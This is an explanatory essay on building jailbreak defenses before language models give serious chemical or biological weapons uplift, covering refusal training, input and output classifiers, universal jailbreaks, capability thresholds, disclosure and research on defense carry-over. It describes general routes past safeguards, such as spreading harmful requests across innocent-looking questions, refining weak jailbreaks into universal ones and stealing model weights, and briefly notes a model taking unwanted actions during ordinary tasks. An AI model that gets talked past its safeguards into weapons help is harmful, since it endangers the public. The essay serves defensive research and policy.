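# Building jailbreak defenses before language models provide serious weapons uplift

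## Jailbreaks, weapons uplift and the question of timing

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The models discussed here are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions on almost anything. Some jailbreaks produce only mildly improper replies, but the worrying ones would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Safeguards are any measures developers take against misuse, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. Robustness is how well a model or its safeguards hold up against someone deliberately trying to defeat them. Researchers disagree about how much robustness developers should build while models are still of little use to someone making a weapon.

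### Why refusal training fails

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns chemistry and virology, among many other subjects, by predicting the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. The developer then trains it to decline certain requests, which changes how it responds but has little effect on what it knows. Methods for deleting the knowledge exist, but they miss some of it and make the model worse at other things, according to ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing from a US policy group.

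Developers can also train models for behaviors other than refusal. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, then trained GPT-5 Thinking to give what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls safe completions. The aim is a reply that is itself harmless, which may mean a partial answer.

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) gives the standard account of why such training fails. One cause is a conflict of objectives. Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can word a request so that the model helps instead of refusing. The other cause is a mismatch in coverage. Pretraining includes nearly every kind of text, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples, so the model can understand and answer some inputs that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports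 experiments in which attacks still succeeded because of that mismatch.

How often refusal training fails depends heavily on who is asking. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86 percent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against a version of Claude with no defense except its own training. Anthropic included many of the most effective attacks it knew, so the figure describes the determined, well-informed attacker who matters here, not the average curious user.

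### One request through a guarded system

Developers add other checks because the model's own training is unreliable. A user of a commercial model might ask about a laboratory procedure that is useful for both a vaccine project and a weapon.

Defenses start at the account level. Most users get the standard safeguards, but a biosecurity laboratory may have good reason to ask questions that are blocked for others. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a vetting process that exempts some known organizations from certain filters. Someone could get around the filters by stealing an exempt customer's access key, or an insider could abuse it. Developers also often know little about who is using their models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

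Next, an input filter checks the request. The filter is usually a classifier that detects harmful exchanges. It can be a separate model or a small component that reads the main model's internal state. It may miss a disguised request or block a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that two such filters placed around a model helped somewhat, but one automated attack still succeeded more than half the time, and one of the filters markedly increased refusals on a test of harmless questions. Developers can choose which error to favor. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this extra range a safety margin. With Claude Fable 5, its 2026 model, a flagged request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused outright.

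If the filter lets the request pass, the model itself may still refuse, though its refusals have the weaknesses already described. If it answers, an output filter reads the reply as it appears and can cut it off. This catches dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. The filter has to keep pace with every conversation on the service, which pushes the developer towards smaller classifiers that need less computing power. Anthropic acknowledged in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its deployed classifiers were smaller than the ones outside testers had attacked at scale, and might therefore be easier to beat.

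Later review can take more time than live filtering. Larger models, and sometimes people, check stored conversations for signs of a breach, within the limits of privacy and data-retention rules. They see more than the live filters do, but by then the user has the answer. The developer can still stop a long project partway through by closing the account or fixing the vulnerability. Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that a deeper flaw exposed by an attack might take weeks or months to fix.

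An attacker can also avoid the company's filters, account checks and later review by stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and running the copy privately. If the model is open-weight, the attacker doesn't need to steal the weights, because anyone can download, run and alter them.

Security engineers call this arrangement defense in depth. ARI calculates that if each of five layers stops 90 percent of attacks, only 0.001 percent get through all five. This assumes that the layers fail independently, which there is good reason to doubt. A request disguised well enough to fool the input filter may fool the model for the same reason. If one attack in a hundred exploits a weakness common to all five layers, at least 1 percent of attacks will get through, a thousand times ARI's figure. Attackers also make adaptive attacks, which they adjust to the particular defense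 they face, and they look for weaknesses the layers share.

### Uplift compared with what?

A breach of all these layers matters only to the extent that the model's output helps someone make a weapon. Weapons uplift is how much more likely or able a person is to make a weapon with the model than with other available resources, so it depends on which resources are counted. A model that only repeats dangerous chemistry found in libraries provides no uplift. Anthropic's 2025 work on classifiers used search engines and textbooks as examples of these other resources.

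It is less clear whether other AI models should count as part of what an attacker already has. Anthropic counts them in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, which compares a jailbreak with whatever tools exist on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. For CBRN weapons, however, the company's 2025 safeguards report used a fixed baseline, defining harm relative to the tools attackers had in 2023.

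These conventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. If five companies release equally capable and equally poorly guarded models in the same month, each model adds nothing compared with its rivals, but all five add a great deal compared with 2023, and a would-be attacker is much better off. The moving baseline suits a company deciding how urgently to patch one jailbreak, but it can hide the extent to which AI has made weapons easier to build.

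### A single answer and a long project

A single forbidden fact seldom seems to add much to what an attacker could learn from textbooks. Anthropic's safeguards are therefore not designed to withhold single facts that are commonly available, though they often do. Its threat model (a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they can spend) describes people with basic scientific training who need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. The experts it consulted, including the biosecurity organization SecureBio, said that weapons work demands knowledge and skill, is prone to failure and has many bottlenecks. Someone stuck at a bottleneck needs advice on what went wrong, then more advice when the remedy fails.

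This is based on expert judgment, and Anthropic has withheld the details because it fears they could help the people it describes. It also acknowledges that a non-expert might get a good plan from a model in a short session and carry it out alone, but it considers this less likely and has left it out of its main analysis for now.

If the danger is sustained help, universal jailbreaks are the main concern. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. A narrow one may unlock only one reply, so the attacker must start again on the next question. In a public contest in February 2025, 339 participants got a guarded version of Claude to answer at least one forbidden question, but only four got answers to all eight. Studies define universal jailbreaks differently. In Anthropic's earlier trial with invited attackers, a universal jailbreak had to yield detailed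 answers to all ten test questions, whereas Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report refers to the majority of questions in a domain. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the term for a technique that works across a range of harmful request categories. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, by this definition, the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Counts from different studies should not be compared without checking the cut-off each one used.

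A jailbreak often damages the ability it unlocks, a loss called the jailbreak tax. When Anthropic graded the successful answers from its contest, they scored lower than an unguarded model's answers on seven of the eight questions, and roughly 30 percent lower overall. Some of that gap exists only because contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed. Still, a weapon-maker relying on incomplete answers has no grader to identify the missing steps. Anthropic therefore concentrates on what it calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which work across a domain and leave the model's abilities largely intact.

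### Capability thresholds

Developers tie these defenses to capability thresholds rather than applying all of them to every model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards must be in place. Developers test a model, compare the result with the threshold, and match the protection to the danger.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use an existing type of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The policy recommends that any developer at that point make a strong case that its measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A model reaches the higher threshold when it can substitute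 for one of the few specialists able to design new weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. At that point, the safeguards should defeat even well-funded teams.

Thresholds are harder to apply than to define, because tests of dangerous ability are slow and hard to interpret, and they get slower as a model nears one. When Anthropic first switched on its stronger protections, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, but it had not established that it did.

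### Three claims about timing

People who say that jailbreak defenses should come "before" dangerous models may mean quite different things.

People who want jailbreak defenses built before language models provide serious weapons uplift may mean that research should start early. Anthropic said it worked on classifiers so that they would be ready for later, more capable models. Such research takes researchers' time and some computing power, and it can be done without ordinary users noticing.

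They may mean instead that developers should deploy defenses early, on models that do not yet require them. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 so that it would be prepared before the need arose and could start improving the safeguards in use. Users do notice defenses once they are deployed, because measures that limit what a system will do tend to hinder good uses along with bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. If a model could not have helped anyone make a weapon anyway, refusing legitimate requests gives the developer experience with the safeguards but little other benefit.

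The most demanding claim is that a company should not release a dangerous model until its defenses hold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At "Critical", the requirement also covers development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a comparable rule in 2025. The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, keeps the existing protections for chemical and biological weapons whatever competitors do, but no longer promises that Anthropic will meet its full industry-wide recommendations alone. Its explicit promises to delay cover models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, and they depend on where rivals stand. Anthropic thinks a fully jailbreak-proof model is probably impossible, so any workable rule has to say how much effort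 a successful attack must take for the defenses to count as holding.

One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. A company might fund research for years while leaving its weaker models lightly guarded, and a regulator might insist on holding back dangerous models without caring when the research began.

Those who want jailbreak defenses built early say they take years to mature, and that developers should learn from attackers during the low-stakes period, when a successful jailbreak cannot yet lead to mass harm. Skeptics question how much of today's defensive work will remain useful against future models and attackers. Others would put the effort elsewhere. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a company can withdraw a model it serves over the internet, and that small-scale misuse will probably come to light before anything larger. In *Safeguards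 in 2025+*, Davies (2025), head of the safeguards team at the UK institute, thought it was probably too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever and more tractable to find and fix them quickly. He also described the testing of 2024 as relatively low-stakes and expected that to change. By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) were warning in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that jailbroken models may already be able to help with chemical or biological weapons, in which case the low-stakes period may be over.

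## The case for building defenses early

O'Gara (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, asked AI safety researchers to work harder on jailbreaks while jailbreaks still did little damage. O'Gara doubted that the models of that year were more useful to a bioterrorist than a textbook or a search engine. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Congress that within two or three years models might be able to fill in the steps those sources leave out. O'Gara also did not expect an easy fix, because a decade of research on similar problems had been disappointing. In the discussion under the post, O'Gara suggested that robustness should take up no more than 5 or 10 percent of safety-focused researchers' work.

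Others had made parts of the argument before, and several have added to it since. Assembled from their writings, it has four premises.

1. Robustness is slow to achieve. O'Gara wrote that it "will likely not be easily solved". FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, had come to a similar view in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).
2. Nobody can date the arrival of serious uplift. OpenAI conceded in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its tests for dangerous models rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people make biological weapons.
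3. A released ability may be hard to recall. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) makes this point about open-weight models, which no one can take back once others have copies.
4. Failures found now are cheap lessons. This was part of Anthropic's reason for guarding Claude Opus 4 early.

If all four are true, developers should start building defenses well before any model requires them. The fullest recent statement of this position is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, which says that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize" and commits the company to working on countermeasures while the danger is still far off. It covers AI risks of every kind, and misuse is only one of them. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from the same year, Anthropic's researchers ask which technical work done today will still be useful to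 the developers of future systems. They list jailbreaks among the open problems but do not argue outright that the defenses must come first.

In 2023, FAR.AI accepted the premises but not the conclusion. It thought that robustness already had plenty of researchers and had made only modest progress, and it was more excited by ways of keeping AI systems safe even when some of their parts can be fooled. Its main worry was that AI systems would exploit one another during training, whereas O'Gara applied the same evidence to human misuse. The agreement among these writers is also less impressive than their number suggests, because their views are not fully independent. O'Gara relies heavily on the work of Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking published defenses, and thanks Dan Hendrycks for his comments. Carlini and Hendrycks had co-written an earlier version of the argument.

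### Slow work and early starts

That earlier version, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, covers machine learning safety as a whole. "We should not procrastinate on safety engineering," they wrote, and they gave two reasons. One is that the most important decisions come early. They cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75 percent of the most critical safety decisions are made early in a system's development. Their example is the Internet, which its designers built as an academic tool without considering security, and which engineers have been patching for decades without fully securing it.

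The other reason to build defenses early is that experts can certify a solution only after it has withstood scrutiny for some time. In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four color theorem (that four colors are enough for any map), and it took years for someone to find the flaw.

For jailbreaks, the point about survival is much stronger than the point about early decisions. Hendrycks et al. warn that older engineering practice may not fit machine learning, and developers can add the classifiers described in the previous section late because they sit around a finished model. On survival, FAR.AI observed in 2023 that every defense has either been broken or not yet been attacked hard. If that is right, a developer can't tell whether a new defense will hold until people have spent time trying to break it.

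The case for starting early depends on how long defenses take to build. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presents his field's past decade as a warning, and O'Gara notes that the best image classifiers still failed on three in ten inputs under a restricted attack. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. It won 97 percent of its games, and training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since such programs are built solely to beat an opponent.

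FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution. It gave a 45 percent chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35 percent chance that they never would. It used a fairly lenient standard, counting a system as robust if nobody could practically exploit it to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller exploits still worked.

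These are guesses, as FAR.AI acknowledged, but the last one poses a problem for the argument, because slowness is a reason to start early only if the work can eventually succeed. FAR.AI's hopeful precedent is cryptography, where codebreakers kept beating codemakers until quite recently. The encryption standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, had not been broken as of 2023. Lasting success can therefore follow a long run of failures, and if the failures continue instead, an early start would still provide partial protection, though not a finished defense.

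Developers also can't count on smarter models to solve the problem. In a later list of research areas for people worried about existential risk, Hendrycks judged that general progress in AI barely helps robustness. The UK institute's testing supports him. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and that the large gains came from companies investing in classifiers and extra training. On one model, his team needed about five hours to break the protections against biological misuse, where the developer had concentrated its effort, and about ten minutes to break those against other kinds of harm.

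The same talk contains the best evidence against a long lead time. Davies compared two models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took about ten minutes, and jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours. If a company can improve that much in half a year, progress may be faster for guarded chatbots than it has been for image classifiers. But seven hours of an expert's time is not much of an obstacle to a determined group. OpenAI's head of safety systems told Axios, in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), that biological safeguards need "near perfection". Reaching that standard may be very slow even if the early gains come quickly, and the argument for starting early depends mostly on how long it takes.

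### A date nobody can give

Amodei's 2023 forecast to Congress of serious uplift in two to three years held up reasonably well. Anthropic switched on its stronger protections with Opus 4 in May 2025. One model earlier, it had judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell short of the threshold but that its successors might not. The timing of serious uplift can therefore be predicted to some extent. But Anthropic could not say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, even with the finished model available to test. A developer that cannot tell when a model has crossed the threshold will have trouble scheduling three years of work to end just before one does.

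Outside forecasts also have wide margins of error. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the result of a controlled trial of how much language models help people in the laboratory. Superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

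That small revision shows that the predicted date of serious uplift can be wrong in either direction. Uplift may come later than people fear, in which case early defenses would be unnecessary for a while. OpenAI argued in June 2025 that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. This argument is more persuasive for research on defenses than for filters that refuse legitimate scientists every day in the meantime.

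### What a developer can take back

Released abilities are hardest to recall from open-weight models, which jailbreak defenses protect least. In *Illusory Safety*, FAR.AI's researchers fine-tuned (further trained) models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the models then complied with most harmful requests. The researchers concluded that society should agree on an acceptable level of risk and act before crossing it. That is good advice about which weights to release, but it isn't a reason to build better input filters.

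O'Gara acknowledges that the case for robustness research requires closed models to be more dangerous than open ones and bad actors to have access to the closed ones. Davies argues that even if strong open models already exist, guarding closed models that stay ahead of them preserves a gap between what defenders and malicious users can do, which gives society time to prepare. On this argument, the defense has only temporary value, perhaps lasting only until open models catch up.

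A company that serves its model over the internet, by contrast, can switch it off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that in the summer of 2026 the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. However, somebody has to notice the misuse first, and a shutdown cannot take back advice the model has already given. Like closing an account, a quick shutdown does more against a long weapon project than against a short exchange.

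### Cheap lessons from weak models

OpenAI has long argued for releasing models in order to learn from them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it hoped for a gradual transition in which people could work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said the argument depends on how AI advances. If dangerous ability arrived in one sudden jump, developers would learn little from the models before it, and it would be sensible to treat each model with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2. If ability grows steadily, working with each system gives developers practice for handling the next one.

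Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued that the statement tips the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His criticism matters here because the limited harm from today's failures can be used to justify releasing a model as easily as guarding one.

It is much better for developers to make their first mistakes with safeguards on a model that cannot help anyone kill thousands of people. OpenAI put early versions of its biological safeguards on o3 and other models that were still below its "High" threshold. It reported that this improved its detection systems and exposed problems in how its human reviewers worked, though it gave no figures. Anthropic's first classifier prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers but refused far too many harmless requests. The next version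 performed about as well on machine-generated tests and raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

One case suggests that using a model reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let a limited group of its staff use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that none of the prior evaluations had captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring access. These failures were unwanted actions the model took during ordinary work, so the lesson may not fully apply to jailbreaks, which occur only when someone attacks the model.

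Serious attackers have little reason to bother with a model that cannot help them. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026) suggests that some may even be saving good jailbreaks for stronger models. Developers therefore hire testers to stand in for these attackers, but the testers are imperfect substitutes. OpenAI found that most expert red-teamers know too little biology to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and most biologists have no experience attacking models, so it pairs them for the most sophisticated tests. Government testers come closer to a capable adversary. According to Anthropic, testers from the US and British institutes built a system that refined a weak jailbreak step by step until it was universal, and the company is using the result to strengthen its safeguards.

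Real attackers are also starting to appear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack planning. Developers would learn a great deal from such attackers, but by the time there are many of them, the failures developers learn from will do more harm.

Testing defenses on a weak model also has limits. Anthropic's researchers want tests that measure whether a jailbreak yields answers useful enough to do real harm, and what actual people would discover with different amounts of effort. The first is hard to measure on a model that has no dangerous help to give. Developers can still use the low-stakes period to learn how often filters block harmless users, how long reviewers take and how fast engineers can fix a vulnerability, since ordinary customers and hired testers supply that evidence. They will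 learn little about how hard a committed weapon-maker would try to break the defenses.

### Publishing attacks

Defenders need to be told about failures to learn from them. Researchers have mostly reported failures by publishing them, which also informs attackers. O'Gara acknowledged this drawback in the discussion under the 2023 post and added that it would grow as the stakes rose.

Published jailbreak research has helped defenders less than one might hope. According to an essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a leading machine learning conference, many jailbreak papers only improve a known attack by a few percent on models already known to be vulnerable. Developers have also often left known vulnerabilities unfixed. Davies's team broke its first model in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. More recently, research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal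 jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Attackers can find those techniques as easily as developers can, and in these cases the developers had not acted on them.

Complete secrecy about jailbreaks can also keep companies from learning that their models are vulnerable. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to report jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons, but both require non-disclosure agreements that forbid any publication without consent, even after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. Some companies may also have nobody to receive such reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

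Their remedy comes from cybersecurity, where a coordination center has collected reports of software flaws since 1988, passed them to the affected companies and arranged for publication once a fix is out. For AI, they would keep the working prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe the attack in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in how reporting works, but the proposal seems right for weapons-related jailbreaks. Publishing an attack on a weak model does no serious harm at the time, but the attack stays public. If it still works on models released three years later, the low-stakes period will have delayed the damage without reducing it.

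### A lead-time example

An example with made-up numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose a good defense takes three years to build, and serious uplift is equally likely to arrive at any time between one and five years from now. The exposure is the time between the arrival of uplift and the completion of the defense.

A developer that starts building defenses now finishes in year three. There is an even chance that uplift arrives after that, in which case there is no exposure, meaning no time when the model provides uplift without finished defenses. Otherwise, uplift arrives between year one and year three, and the exposure lasts up to two years, or one year on average. The expected exposure is therefore 0.5 years.

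A developer that waits a year finishes in year four. The chance that uplift arrives first is now three in four, and the average exposure in those cases is 1.5 years, so the expected exposure is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 years. A developer that waits for uplift before starting is exposed for the full three years.

A developer who starts now still faces an average of half a year of exposure, entirely because the arrival date is uncertain. The average arrival date is year three, exactly when that developer finishes, so starting now would leave no exposure if uplift were certain to come on that date. Each extra day of delay adds, on average, a day of exposure multiplied by the chance that uplift arrives before the defense is ready. That chance rises with delay, from 50 percent for a developer starting now to 75 percent for one starting in a year.

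So far the example assumes that all the early work remains useful, which is doubtful. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The carry-over share, written *f*, is the fraction of today's defensive work that remains useful against future models and attackers. Let it apply to all work done before uplift arrives, up to the three years that the defense requires. In the half of cases where uplift arrives before year three, the early starter has done two years of work on average. In the other half it has done all three. The average is 2.5 years, of which 2.5*f* remains useful, and the developer must do the rest while exposed:

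expected exposure = 3 − 2.5*f* years.

A developer that starts in a year does an average of 1.875 years of work before arrival, so the same reasoning gives 3 − 1.875*f*.

| Start of work | All early work carries over (*f* = 1) | Half carries over (*f* = 0.5) | None carries over (*f* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5 years | 1.75 years | 3 years |
| In one year | 1.125 years | 2.06 years | 3 years |
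| When uplift arrives | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

If half the work carries over, starting now saves 1.25 years compared with waiting until models provide serious weapons uplift, but less than four months compared with starting next year. Starting early gains nothing if none of the work carries over.

The example doesn't account for the possibility that people work faster in an emergency. FAR.AI argued in 2023 that once much of the economy depends on AI, robustness could attract as much money as all of information security does today, and AI systems could do part of the research. If work goes three times as fast after uplift arrives, waiting leaves one year of exposure instead of three, and at *f* = 0.5 the advantage of having started now falls from fifteen months to five. FAR.AI added that attackers would also have better tools and stronger motives by then, so the speed-up might be smaller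 than it looks.

The three-year figure matters just as much. If a good defense takes one year, a developer that starts now is always ready in time, and one that waits for uplift is exposed for a year. If defenses fail permanently, which FAR.AI gives a 35 percent chance, no starting date is early enough. The arithmetic also gives an unfinished defense no value, although it would stop some attackers, and assumes that the developer releases the dangerous model regardless. A developer willing to delay the release until its defense was ready could lose sales by starting late instead of putting the public at risk.

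## The case that today's work will not fit future models

In the lead-time example, a developer that starts early gains nothing if none of its early work remains useful. Skeptics have three independent reasons to think the carry-over share is low. Future models may fail in different ways from today's. Their attackers may have more skill and more money. And the harms researchers measure now may be poor stand-ins for work on a weapon.

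### New models, new weaknesses

A developer that fixes a jailbreak on one model hopes the fix, or at least the knowledge behind it, will help with the next. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) tested a very favorable case, in which the next model is the old one trained again on the same data.

Chang and colleagues started with 75 small models of a billion parameters each. Three models were pretrained on each of 25 collections of text, differing only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order in which it reads the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. Finally, they tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on all 150 models and compared which prompts worked.

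Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement. For models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. Out of 91 attack templates, the one that succeeded most often on one model was also the most successful on the other in 67 percent of pairs from the same run, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different runs. A new commercial model differs from its predecessor in much more than the random seed, so a developer's list of the most dangerous attacks may go out of date with each new model.

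But the same experiment found considerable carry-over between models. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7 percent less often on a model from another run. Changing the training data as well lowered the correlation only a little further, to 0.779. The models were also tiny by current standards and had no classifiers around them. A developer can keep a separate classifier when it replaces the model, but would have to retrain a component that reads the old model's internal state.

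Some protection may also disappear as models improve. Attackers who got past a model's safeguards often got worse answers, and this loss of quality, called the jailbreak tax, gave defenders some protection they hadn't designed. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the loss shrinks in more capable models and almost vanishes in Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. A developer that relied on the tax as part of its defenses would have to replace it.

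### Attackers who have not shown up yet

Most of the people who jailbreak models today are researchers, paid testers and hobbyists. A group trying to make a weapon might have more money and patience than any of them, and no interest in telling anyone what it found. Davies said in December 2025 that each time defenders made progress, his government team came up with more sophisticated attacks, and that he expected this to continue wherever there were determined adversaries. Defenses tuned to the attackers of 2026 may therefore be poorly suited to stopping such a group.

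Today's safety tests may already be a poor fit for real misuse. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests mostly check whether a model refuses an openly harmful request, while real misuse is often spread over many questions that look harmless one at a time. Its example is the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he didn't ask how to build a bomb.

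Brown and colleagues compared overt and covert approaches on 50 difficult multiple-choice biology questions. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1 percent correctly, because it nearly always refused. The best conventional jailbreak they tried raised this to 19 percent, and the covert approach reached 51 percent. The covert approach had its clearest advantage on the model best defended against open requests. On several models with weaker refusals, conventional jailbreaks did as well or better.

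If that pattern holds, a company could spend years hardening its model against blunt requests and barely hinder a patient attacker. The defense that Brown and colleagues find promising examines a user's questions together over time, and building it is different work from improving a filter for single messages. Anthropic's threat model already assumes this kind of attacker, who asks dozens of questions over weeks or months, but the company still has to distinguish that attacker from the many students and scientists who ask similar things.

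### Stand-ins for weapons work

Researchers can't publish real weapons questions or let volunteers follow a model's instructions to see whether a weapon results, so they use substitutes. Brown and colleagues found that many collections of harmful requests are too easy. Most of the tasks can be completed with a web search or an open-weight model without safeguards, so a jailbreak that succeeds on them gives the attacker no uplift. They also found that collections testing dangerous knowledge contain harder questions, but models rarely refuse them. Two versions of Claude Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in a leading collection, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a defense works.

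The researchers tried to produce questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse and strong unguarded models can answer. Only about 1 percent of their 4,800 candidates qualified. Scores on the remaining biology questions closely tracked a model's general ability in biology, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for the leading collection. This is a real improvement, but it also shows how little the older scores reflected that ability. Even the new questions are multiple-choice, and their answer key comes from agreement among several models rather than from laboratory results. They do not test whether a model could help a weapon-maker fix a procedure that keeps failing.

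Attack success rates are also hard to interpret. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) distinguishes whether the model answered from whether the answer was correct, which a plain success rate does not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things or rely on measurements of low validity. A developer might see the attack success rate against its models fall for three years without knowing whether it had become any harder to get help with a weapon.

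### The warning of another wasted decade

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who have spent their careers on robustness, warn that a second decade of research may fail to produce meaningful progress, as they think the first did. Carlini, one of the four authors, gave the account of that first decade that O'Gara used as a reason to start early. Carlini and Rando now work at Anthropic.

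They compare this problem to attacks on image classifiers. In the standard version, an attacker may change each pixel by a tiny fixed amount and wins if the classifier gives the wrong label, so everyone can agree on what counts as a win. The attacker can also calculate which changes will increase the classifier's error the most, so a program can find something close to the worst case. Even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved.

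Jailbreaks are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. No formal definition of a harmful answer exists, and some apparent successes reveal no weakness, as when a user gets harmful text by asking the model to repeat a passage the user supplied. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may type. Image attacks were limited in how much they could change the pixels because replacing a picture of a dog with one of a cat isn't an interesting attack. A language model should never give out weapons instructions, so the attacker may use any input.

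They are also harder to solve. Text comes in separate pieces that an attacker can't change by small amounts, and automatic searches for jailbreaks are often little better than random. Human experts still find the best attacks. This makes defense harder, because defenders want a program that finds the worst case so they can train against it. Instead, they train against known attacks or put filters around the model, and neither comes with a guarantee.

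Evaluation may be the worst of the problems. Early studies searched a model's reply for set phrases. Most now use another language model to judge whether the reply is harmful, but these judges make mistakes, can be fooled, and in many setups count any reply short of a refusal as a successful jailbreak. A defense whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. People without expertise also judge badly, since they can't tell whether bomb instructions would work. Because companies update their closed models without announcing it, other teams often can't repeat a test.

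Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They also describe a useful check that the field has lost. With images, researchers could let an attack alter the picture without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, so a failure meant something was wrong with the test. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so researchers can't easily tell whether a failed attack means the defense is strong or the attack is weak.

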